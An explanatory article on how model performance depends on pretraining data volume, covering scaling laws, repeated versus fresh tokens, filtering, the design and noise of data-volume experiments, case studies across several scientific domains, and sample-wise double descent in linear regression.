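# Does more pretraining data always help? How performance depends on data volume, and how to prune a pretraining dataset

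## What "more data" means in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a modern machine-learning model. Developers start with a network full of random numbers, have it predict missing pieces of a very large collection of text, images or other recordings, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions. This produces a base model, which further training adapts to particular uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because such runs are expensive, the amount and choice of data matter a good deal.

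The standard advice to pretrain on as much data as possible is usually right. But in some settings performance peaks at an intermediate dataset size, and in others a well-chosen subset beats the full dataset. Whether these cases contradict the standard advice depends on what "more data" means, and researchers use the phrase for at least three different changes to a training run.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

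A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole word or part of one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, so ten tokens make roughly seven words. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the standard measure of its size.

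A model can be trained on the same text more than once, so there are two ways to count its data. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Training tokens (D) are the tokens the model processes, including repeats. With R full passes over the dataset, or epochs, D = R × U. For example, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on estimating training compute describe an unnamed language model that went through 61 billion unique tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

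The most common measure of success is held-out loss, the average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next, so lower is better. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.4. A loss of 2.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 8%.

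Most people want a low loss because they want good downstream performance, meaning performance on the tasks they later use the model for, such as answering exam questions or classifying medical images. They may use the base model directly or first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the task. Loss and downstream performance tend to improve together, but they are separate measurements.

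### The scaling law behind "more is better"

The belief that more data is better can be traced fairly precisely to Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), provided the other two were not the bottleneck. Under a power law, each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same proportion, which for data was about 6%. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must eventually, and that increasing model size or data while holding the other fixed brings diminishing returns.

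Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised favouring model size over data. A developer with ten times the compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), concluding from more than 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and data look less useful relative to size.

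Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the conclusion at scale. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is only one pair of runs, as they acknowledge, but the gap was large and appeared on nearly every task.

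The formula they fitted to their runs has become the standard description of what data buys:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding words never fully determine the next one. A/N^a is the loss added because the model has only N parameters, even if it is trained perfectly. B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, because the model has seen only a sample of the possible text and has made only a limited number of adjustments. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses.

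The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 data points from one of that paper's figures and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They imply that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how Chinchilla was trained, whereas the original constants implied about 70. Some of the constants are still imprecise (the standard error on B is more than half its value), so the losses below are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

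For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size penalty and the data penalty are each 0.36, and the total loss is 2.53. Doubling the tokens multiplies the data penalty by 2^(−0.3658), or 0.78, and leaves the other terms unchanged. The loss falls to 2.45 at 40 billion tokens, 2.39 at 80 billion and 2.34 at 160 billion. Each doubling lowers the loss by about 22% less than the one before. More data cannot bring this model's loss below 2.17, the sum of E and its size penalty.

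The cost goes the other way. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by counting operations. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That gives 6N operations per token, and for a whole run

C = 6ND

The estimate applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, and it omits a part of the computation that grows with input length but is small in large models. It is good enough that the European Commission offers it to developers for checking whether a model meets the compute thresholds in EU law. For the example, C is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The first doubling of the data therefore takes another 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and lowers the loss by 0.080. The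 second takes twice as many additional operations and lowers the loss by 0.062.

Twenty tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use has good reason to go far beyond it, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives ratios of one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher, and of about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The formula suggests that exceeding the ratio moderately raises the loss only slightly. If the developer in the example uses the doubled budget entirely for tokens, the loss is only about 0.003 higher than if they had split it evenly between tokens and parameters.

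The formula is quite reliable in the middle of the range. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked it against two large grids of training runs and found it accurate except where model size and data were badly out of balance, where its errors reached several percent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that general-purpose regression methods fit Hoffmann's own data better. But the formula's shape matters more than its accuracy when asking whether more data can hurt. The term B/D^b can only shrink as D grows, and the same limitation applies to the improved version that Videau and colleagues propose and to the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues. None of these formulas can show a decline in performance as data grows, whatever numbers are fitted to them, so their success is not evidence that declines don't happen.

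### Three changes under one name

Doubling the data for the 1-billion-parameter model could mean training longer on fresh tokens, keeping the run the same length but replacing repeated tokens with new ones, or loosening the filter that decides which documents are good enough to train on. As an example of the last case, suppose the pool of all available data holds 200 billion tokens before filtering, and the filter used to keep the best tenth but now keeps the best fifth.

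| Change | Before | After | Compute | Repeats | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training longer | 20 billion tokens, one pass | 40 billion tokens, one pass | Doubles, to 2.4 × 10²⁰ | None before or after | Same |
| Replacing repeats | 10 billion tokens, two passes | 20 billion tokens, one pass | Same, 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Second pass disappears | Same |
| Loosening the filter | 20 billion tokens, all from the best tenth of the pool | 20 billion tokens, drawn at random from the best fifth | Same, 1.2 × 10²⁰ | None before or after | Falls |

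Training longer is the change the scaling law describes. When D rises from 20 to 40 billion tokens, the predicted loss falls by 0.08. This prediction holds only if the extra tokens are fresh and come from the same kind of text as the first 20 billion.

When new tokens replace repeats, neither N nor D changes, so the formula predicts no effect. This is an artefact of how Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it. All their runs used less than one epoch of data, so the number of training tokens always equalled the number of unique tokens, and the fit could not separate their effects. (Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text, including 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia articles.) In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) make this limitation one of their main criticisms of the formula. Their replacement has three penalties instead of two. One depends on N and one on D, much as before.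 The third, N^c/U^d, represents overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it predicts new ones worse. This penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the number of unique examples, so a model can be too large for its data. More data, whether unique or repeated, still never raises the predicted loss.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes two ways to judge a run that repeats its data. Comparing it with a single pass over the same unique tokens shows whether the repetition was worth the extra compute. Comparing it with a run of the same length on fresh tokens shows how much the shortage of data hurt performance. Two passes over 10 billion tokens can look good on the first comparison and only slightly bad on the second, because a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text. If each repeated token counts for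 0.9 of a fresh one, training for the second pass lowers the loss by 0.08, and replacing the repeated tokens with fresh ones lowers it by less than 0.01 more. The replacement needs no extra compute if fresh tokens are available.

Of the three changes, loosening the filter is the hardest to study in isolation. The set that passes the filter doubles to 40 billion tokens, but a run of the old length still processes only 20 billion, and about half of these now come from documents that the stricter filter rejected. The model therefore trains on about 10 billion fewer tokens of higher-rated text and 10 billion more of lower-rated text. This doesn't reduce repetition, because the original run repeated nothing. If the developer uses all 40 billion tokens, compute doubles too, so the experiment combines a looser filter with longer training. If the strict filter had left so little text that the run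 repeated it many times, loosening the filter also replaces repeated text with new text. Published comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data often combine some of these changes, and it can take a while to work out which. "Quality" here means only the filter's rating, which may be a poor guide to what a model can learn from a document.

The scaling law doesn't directly help with this case either, because it has no term for data quality. Bryant and Liu point out that each set of fitted constants holds only for one distribution of training data. A looser filter changes that distribution, so it could change all five constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, which is some evidence that the change matters. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data was of high quality,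 but labelled this as speculation.

Performance can rise under one kind of "more data" and fall under another, even with the same model and the same source of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six, although training longer on it brought steady improvement. With a lot of compute, it gave the best results. This experiment could fairly be described as showing either that more data hurt or that it helped, so someone planning a training run needs to know what changed and what stayed fixed.

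Two early papers both plot loss against a quantity of data they call D, but they varied it differently. Hoffmann and colleagues increased D by training longer on fresh text. Kaplan and colleagues trained one model on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run once the loss on test text no longer fell. A pass over their smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, took only 40 parameter updates, so runs on small subsets went over the same text repeatedly. Along their curve, the number of unique tokens, the amount of repetition and the length of training could all change at once.

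## How to measure the effect of data volume, and what measurements show

A data-volume curve plots a model's performance against the amount of its pretraining data. Drawing one takes several training runs, and the hard part is making them differ only in the amount of data. In several published curves that seem to show performance falling at large dataset sizes, something else also changed between runs, so it helps to know the procedure before looking at the results.

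### Drawing the curve

The experimenter starts by shuffling the pool and taking, say, the first 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of it. These subsets are nested (each contains all the smaller ones), so neighbouring points differ only in the examples that the larger subset adds. Shuffling keeps the mixture of sources roughly the same at every size. Logarithmic spacing suits a power law, whereas equal steps of 10% would use most of the budget on sizes where performance changes little. For example, *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026), a paper on models of particle collisions, used 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million examples.

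If the subsets are not random, performance can fall as they grow for reasons unrelated to size. For example, if a developer adds sources in order of quality, best first, performance may peak where the good sources run out, even though it would have kept improving with larger random samples of the same pool.

The experimenter must then decide whether to hold epochs or compute fixed. With epochs fixed, training on ten times the data takes ten times the compute, so the curve combines the effect of new examples with the effect of longer training. If compute is fixed instead, every run processes the same number of tokens, and smaller subsets are repeated more often. The curve then shows the effect of replacing repeated examples with new ones. It necessarily flattens once a subset is too large for the run to finish a single pass, because adding more data no longer increases the number of distinct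 examples the model sees.

With a fixed number of epochs, larger datasets mean longer training, which can create a false peak in performance if long training itself harms the downstream task. This may have happened in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026), which pretrained a 4.87-million-parameter model on molecules written as strings of characters, using four epochs on each of five datasets from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens. Performance on 36 downstream tasks typically improved up to 2.7 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined from 5.3 billion, although the pretraining loss kept falling.

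They also followed a single run on the largest dataset through 17 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Downstream performance peaked before the end of the first epoch, at fewer than 42 billion training tokens. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss tended to go with worse results when they trained only a simple linear predictor on top of the frozen model. Four epochs come to about 11 billion training tokens on the 2.7-billion-token dataset and about 170 billion on the full dataset, so the decline on large datasets could be an effect of longer training. An experimenter with enough compute can separate these effects by plotting performance against dataset size twice, once with the number of epochs fixed and once with the number of training tokens fixed.

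Each run also needs its own learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower, or anneal, the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss often drops noticeably as they do. Checkpoints from a single run on the full dataset can't replace separate runs, because only the last checkpoint has finished annealing. The earlier ones look worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues found in the earlier scaling law. The curve can also show a false peak if the largest run ends before its learning rate has come down, because it can then score below a smaller run that finished annealing.

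Regularization, which covers techniques that limit overfitting, needs retuning at each dataset size. The most common technique is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. A small dataset repeated many times usually needs more weight decay than a large one. Tuning weight decay at a middle size and reusing that setting everywhere favors the middle size, which may then appear to be the best. The batch size, the number of examples used for each update, needs retuning for the same reason. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on repeated data, tended to do best at intermediate batch sizes.

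The tuning should account for the downstream task as well as the loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. Models with lower loss usually did better downstream, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss did worse.

Training the same model twice with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data, gives two somewhat different models. With one run per size, an apparent peak at an intermediate size is therefore likely even if size has no effect. If five sizes perform equally well, each is equally likely to get the best score, so the best score falls at one of the three intermediate sizes in 60% of experiments. With fourteen sizes, the figure is 86%. Repeating pretraining several times at each size addresses this problem but takes a lot of compute, and many studies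 repeat only fine-tuning, which takes less.

Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints of a single training run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found such fluctuations throughout the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter model, in every task category except machine translation. Smaller models behaved similarly. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces this variation.

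Finally, the experimenter should report held-out loss, measured on the same text for every size, beside the task scores, because different tasks can disagree on whether more data helps. In *FastDraft*, Zafrir, Margulis and colleagues at Intel Labs (2024) built small draft models that guess the next few tokens so that a large model only has to check them. Speed depends on the acceptance rate, the share of guesses that the large model accepts. They pretrained a 120-million-parameter draft model on random subsets of 2, 5 and 10 billion tokens. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 199.6 to 167.7 to 147.4. The acceptance rate rose from 29.7% to 33.1% when the models continued short stories, but fell from 28.4% to 25.1% on a set of instructions. On news summaries it went from 36.2% to 36.6% and then down to 35.1%. The falling perplexity shows that the model was still getting better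 at predicting text, so any harm from more data was specific to the task.

### How large a difference noise can produce

A task score is an average over a limited number of questions, and another set of questions would have given a slightly different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The squared errors of two independent runs add, so the standard error of their difference is √(1.55² + 1.55²), or about 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 4.3 points here. Chance could therefore easily produce a drop from 60% with half the data to 57% with all of it.

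The calculation treats the errors of the two runs as unrelated. In practice both models usually answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard, so part of the error cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired comparison:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points to about 1.5, and the confidence interval shrinks to 3 points either way. This only requires keeping the answers to individual questions. Even then, narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 9,200 questions, far more than many benchmarks contain.

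The standard error can also be too small when many questions concern the same passage. A model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Models that choose their words at random add more noise, since they may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on the mathematics test MATH500, this randomness typically contributed more than twice as much standard error as the choice of questions. Having each model answer every question several times then reduces the standard error considerably.

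Another option is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, rather than counting right and wrong answers. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* uses bits per byte, a form of loss computed on the answer text, because accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint, especially in small models. A continuous measure also shows small improvements that don't change the model's first choice.

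The calculations above leave out variation between pretraining runs. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across training seeds. In the paired example, the standard error of the difference then rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, and adding more questions could never bring it below 1.4. Published error bars often omit this variation, which matters for almost every curve below.

### Curves that peak or wander

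The most careful experiment that found a peak comes from drug discovery. In *Transformers for molecular property prediction*, Sultan, Rausch-Dupont and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a model with about 89 million parameters on 0%, 30%, 60% and 100% of roughly 1.3 million molecules. The 0% version kept its random initial parameters. They then froze each model, fed its internal representations of molecules to a simpler predictor (a random forest), and tested the predictions on seven datasets covering properties such as solubility and how quickly the liver clears a drug.

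Pretraining helped on all seven datasets, but the full pretraining set was never clearly the best. On four datasets, either the 30% or the 60% version outperformed it (P < 0.01), and on the other three at least one of them matched it. The 30% version was better than the 60% version for permeability, worse for three other datasets, and not significantly different on the remaining three.

In this test, models given more distinct molecules also trained for longer. Every run lasted 20 epochs with the same batch size, so training took about 1.6 million updates on the full dataset and 490,000 on the 30% subset. Each run followed its own learning-rate schedule, and the validation curves showed no overfitting to the pretraining task. The models had not fully converged, so their ranking might change with more training.

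The P-values need some care because Sultan and colleagues describe only one pretrained model per size. They repeated their cross-validation 25 times, but the repeats only changed which parts of each dataset the random forest was trained on. Their tests therefore give good evidence that one particular model trained on 30% produced more useful representations than one trained on 100%, but much weaker evidence that the same would happen if both sizes were pretrained again with new seeds. The repeated tests also reuse the same few thousand molecules, so they are not fully independent. The predictors were weak throughout, explaining between 2% and 33% of the variation in the property in the main test. Further training on at most 4,000 unlabelled molecules from the task, with chemical properties as the target, raised this share by about 20 percentage points on average, which no increase in the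 pretraining dataset had done.

Sultan and colleagues suspect that redundancy limits the value of large molecular datasets, but their experiment does not test this. They grouped the molecules into clusters of similar structures and drew each subset proportionally from every cluster, which is a good way to isolate the effect of size because larger subsets would not give better results merely by being more diverse. Testing redundancy would require comparing two sets of the same size, one with many near-duplicates and one with few.

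In *Better with Less*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) used the term "curse of big data" for the idea that more data can hurt when training models on graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as social or citation networks. They ran two experiments with a model that learns to recognise whether two small pieces of network come from the same neighbourhood. In the first, they took more and more training samples from the same eleven graph datasets, and whether this helped depended on the downstream task. In the second, they kept the number of samples constant but spread them over more datasets, which brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

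Only the experiment with more samples increased the volume of data. The one with more datasets changed the mixture, which is closer to loosening a filter. Neither experiment measured redundancy. For each number of datasets, Xu and colleagues ran five trials with randomly chosen combinations, and the results varied dramatically. This makes it hard to establish a decline from one number to the next, but it is decent evidence that the choice of datasets matters more than how many there are. They fitted their curves for sample size to the best-performing models at each size, so a few lucky runs could shape the whole curve.

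Proteins offer a natural experiment, because the public databases keep growing. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, took 14 existing models, each pretrained on one yearly snapshot of UniRef100, a database of protein sequences, from 2011 to 2024. They asked each model how probable it found thousands of mutated proteins and compared the answers with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work. The agreement, a rank correlation, averaged 0.38 in the best year. It rose over the period as a whole but not steadily, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database grew from 134 million to 262 million sequences. (The text of the paper puts the addition at a billion sequences, but its own table implies 128 million.)

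These snapshots are not random subsets, so they differ in more than size. The mixture of organisms and protein families changes from year to year, as does the similarity between sequences, and curators also remove entries. Each year has only one training run, so the dip could be partly noise. However, later models tended to make worse predictions for proteins with few known relatives and better ones for proteins with many, which suggests that the dip isn't all noise. An unlucky random seed would not obviously cause that split, but the continued growth of well-covered families in the database might.

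Redundancy has increased. Grouping sequences that are at least 50% identical leaves 31 groups per 100 sequences in the 2011 snapshot and 16 in the 2024 one. But redundancy rose over the whole period, which fits the timing of the dip poorly. The number of groups per 100 sequences also fell from 28 to 22 between 2014 and 2018, and Spinner and colleagues think the sequences added in those years contributed more to the models. They suggest redundancy as one of several difficulties with biological data but do not test whether it caused the dip. They also reject the conclusion that protein models have enough data, because the results still depend so much on which sequences a snapshot contains.

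The smallest model in this group has the neatest peak. Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, pretrained a model of 33,000 parameters on piano music, transferred its internal layers to a new model, and trained that one on English text. The music came in chunks of 257 tokens. With 3,000 chunks, the final perplexity on English was 403.9. It fell to 366.7 with 12,000 chunks and rose again to 375.4 with 36,000. Without music it was 421.5. Nomura's explanation is that such a tiny model can absorb only so much musical structure, and that further music adds redundancy or noise. To test the part about capacity, he repeated the comparison with larger models and found that the peak disappeared:

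| Parameters | Perplexity without music | With 12,000 chunks | With 36,000 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 (second run) | 418.9 | 364.3 | 375.4 |
| 130,000 | 263.3 | 222.2 | 215.0 |
| 400,000 | 167.2 | 149.1 | 140.0 |

The trend across model sizes is plausible, but the peak may be due to chance. All the figures in the table, and the original peak, come from a single seed. When Nomura repeated the language stage for the 12,000-chunk model with five seeds, its perplexity averaged 373.2, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The original result of 366.7 was better than this average, which is only 2.2 below the single result for 36,000 chunks. Nomura did not repeat the 36,000-chunk condition. If it varies as much, the original gap of 8.7 between the two conditions is about 1.6 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. The true variation is probably larger, because all five seeds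 started from the same music model.

Nomura trained on each amount of music until the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs, so the number of repeats and the length of training could both change with dataset size. He did not test redundancy separately. With the synthetic music he used for comparison, perplexity fell from 401.5 to 383.9 to 370.7 over the same three sizes, with no peak.

### Flat and rising curves

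In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 1.1 billion parameters twice, once on tissue images from roughly 12,000 microscope slides and once on images from a random quarter of those slides. The average score on ten tasks was 0.815 with all the slides and 0.807 with a quarter of them. The researchers reasonably conclude that going from about 3,000 to 12,000 slides brings limited gains.

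The model pretrained on the full dataset scored higher on five of the ten tasks, the model pretrained on a quarter of it scored higher on three, and they tied on two. Most of the overall difference comes from BreakHis, a test of breast tissue, where the full-data model scored 0.950 and the quarter-data model 0.879. Without BreakHis, their averages are 0.7997 and 0.7994. The mean difference across all ten tasks is 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.009, and each model was pretrained only once. The result is compatible with either no gain from quadrupling the data or a gain of 0.02.

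Grandhi and colleagues kept the other training settings constant, so adding data mainly replaced repeated images with new ones without lengthening training. Extra data should help least in this kind of comparison, provided that the model can still learn from the repeats. They also initialised their model from one that Meta had pretrained on ordinary photographs. It already scored 0.74 before training on any pathology images, compared with 0.37 for a model with random parameters, which left less room for the slides to improve it. They did not test whether the slides were redundant. Because they compared only two dataset sizes, their results cannot distinguish a plateau from slow growth or from a peak between the two sizes.

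McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, pretrained a model on 10%, 40% and 100% of 98,588 three-dimensional chest CT scans, then fine-tuned it to detect lung cancer and other diseases. The full dataset gave the best results on every downstream task, and performance tended to decline with less data. The pattern also held for hospitals whose scans were not used in training.

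They ran each fine-tuning five times with different seeds and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, which makes this better evidence than most. Still, some of the tests are small (two of the cancer test sets contain only 18 cancers each), and they appear to have varied the seed only for fine-tuning, as a full pretraining run took 25 days. All the tasks share the same few pretrained models, so one unlucky pretraining run would have lowered many scores together. The main run lasted 400 epochs. If the smaller runs did too, this comparison again combined more distinct scans with longer training.

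This dataset contained a lot of redundancy. Nearly half of it came from a Turkish collection in which 25,692 scans of 21,304 patients yielded 46,330 volumes, because the same scan can be reconstructed in more than one way. Performance kept rising anyway, so heavy repetition does not by itself imply a plateau. McConnell and colleagues also compared the 10% sample, which mixed many sources, with a set of similar size from a single British screening programme. Pretraining on the mixed sample gave better results on several tasks, including one that used scans from the British programme, but the two sets gave similar results on most tasks from unfamiliar hospitals. This comparison tests diversity directly, and it supports paying attention to what the added examples contain.

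Language model performance typically rises with more data and slowly flattens. *EvoLM* (2025) covers models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on between 10 and 320 billion tokens. Scores on standard language tasks improved steadily, with rapidly diminishing returns beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is four to eight times the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed training budget. The scaling law would predict this flattening when models are trained for longer. Some scores after fine-tuning may have declined, a separate problem that a later section covers.

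Which of these shapes appears can depend on how much labelled data the downstream task has. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* compared seven ways of pretraining a small model, each on four dataset sizes, for the task of recognising the debris of a particle called the top quark. When the pretrained models were fine-tuned on plenty of labelled examples, more pretraining data almost always helped. When the same pretrained models were fine-tuned on only 10,000 labelled examples, most of the seven methods showed essentially no improvement as the pretraining set grew a thousandfold.

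The protein results lean the opposite way, as one might expect if pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. When Spinner and colleagues trained a simple predictor on laboratory measurements, the correlation rose to 0.52 with a tenth of the measurements and to about 0.675 with 80% of them, and the year of the pretraining snapshot no longer made a consistent difference. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree. For instance, the whole model adapted to the task in one, while it stayed frozen in the other. Anyone drawing a data-volume curve should therefore use about as many labelled examples as the application will have.

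### How often task scores follow the loss

Language models' performance on downstream tasks often follows irregular curves, even though their pretraining loss is so predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. They plotted performance on each task against held-out loss and sorted the results into six patterns. In 18 tasks (39%), which they call predictable, performance rose smoothly as the loss fell. In the other 28, performance fell, changed direction, rose with a lot of scatter, showed no clear trend, or stayed flat before rising abruptly and levelling off.

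This result is a useful warning about individual tasks, but the 39% figure is easy to over-interpret. Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots by informal criteria, and other researchers might sort them differently. The figure also depends on the set of tasks and the range of models. The models along each curve differ in size as well as in training data, so a curve that changes direction is not evidence that more data hurt.

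The details of a test can change the pattern it shows. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both groups had used. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the first set of results but improved steadily in the second. The two groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one version of the test offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the first group's models covered a wide enough range to show one. Some apparent irregularity therefore comes from the measurement and would disappear with a better one.

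The choice of held-out text can also change which pretraining dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models were better at answering questions about conversations. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models were better at a given loss, although no model's answers had changed.

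Held-out loss is more dependable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. Sagawa and Kojima's chemical models are an exception, because their loss kept improving while their task scores did not. The rule may therefore not extend far beyond language. Where it holds, a developer can use loss to judge the effect of training longer on the same kind of text. Comparing a strict filter with a loose one changes the training data, so the developer has to rely on task scores for that decision, even though they are noisy.

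## Why adding examples can worsen a model that only just fits its data

More data can raise a model's error on new examples, even if the extra data is as good as the rest and nothing else changes. This can happen when the dataset grows to about the largest size that the model can fit exactly. Test error falls at first, rises to a peak near that point, and then falls again. Researchers call this sample-wise double descent because the error falls twice.

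The effect is older than modern neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues with linear classifiers and artificial data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a linear model and an 18-layer image network. The linear case is the best place to start because its error has an exact formula.

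### The peak in linear regression

Suppose each example has d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its target is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance s. The learner estimates the d true weights, whose squares add up to 1, from n examples. Error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free target, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

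With fewer examples than features, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every target exactly. Minimum-norm regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if all the weights start at zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved a general formula for the error. If the model uses all d features, it reduces to

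error = (1 − n/d) + s × n/(d − n − 1), for n ≤ d − 2

error = s × d/(n − d − 1), for n ≥ d + 2

In the narrow gap between these two cases, where n is within one of d, the expected error is infinite.

The term 1 − n/d is the share of the signal that the model misses. The n examples span only n of the d directions in feature space, and minimum-norm regression leaves the weights at zero in all the others. Because the spanned directions are random, they contain, on average, a share n/d of the squared length of the true weights.

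The other term comes from fitting the noise. To fit the noise in one target without changing the fit to the others, the learner can only use the part of that example's feature vector that is perpendicular to all the other examples' vectors. If this part has length r, fitting noise of size e changes the weights by e/r and adds e²/r² to the error. The other n − 1 vectors span n − 1 dimensions, so r² is the sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and 1/r² averages 1/(d − n − 1). Multiplying by the noise variance s and the number of examples n gives s × n/(d − n − 1). The missing signal and the fitted noise are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add.

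Once there are more examples than features, the data covers every direction, so no signal is missing. No set of weights can fit all the targets exactly, so least squares minimizes the total squared error instead, and much of the noise averages out. The same calculation, with examples and features swapped, gives s × d/(n − d − 1).

For d = 100 and s = 0.25, the formula gives these errors:

| Examples | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Total error |
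|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the peak, the model performs best with about 50 examples, and it needs 135 to do better. With 75 to 125 examples, it performs worse than a model that always predicts zero.

Near the peak, very few solutions fit every point, and they have to fit the noise as well. With 50 examples there are many solutions to choose from, and the smallest has modest weights, but 90 examples leave much less choice. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, points out that a new example near the peak lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover. Only a small part of it is new, and fitting its noise along that part takes very large weights. In the worked case, the squares of the fitted weights add up to about 0.76 with 50 examples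 and 3.4 with 90, compared with 1 for the true weights.

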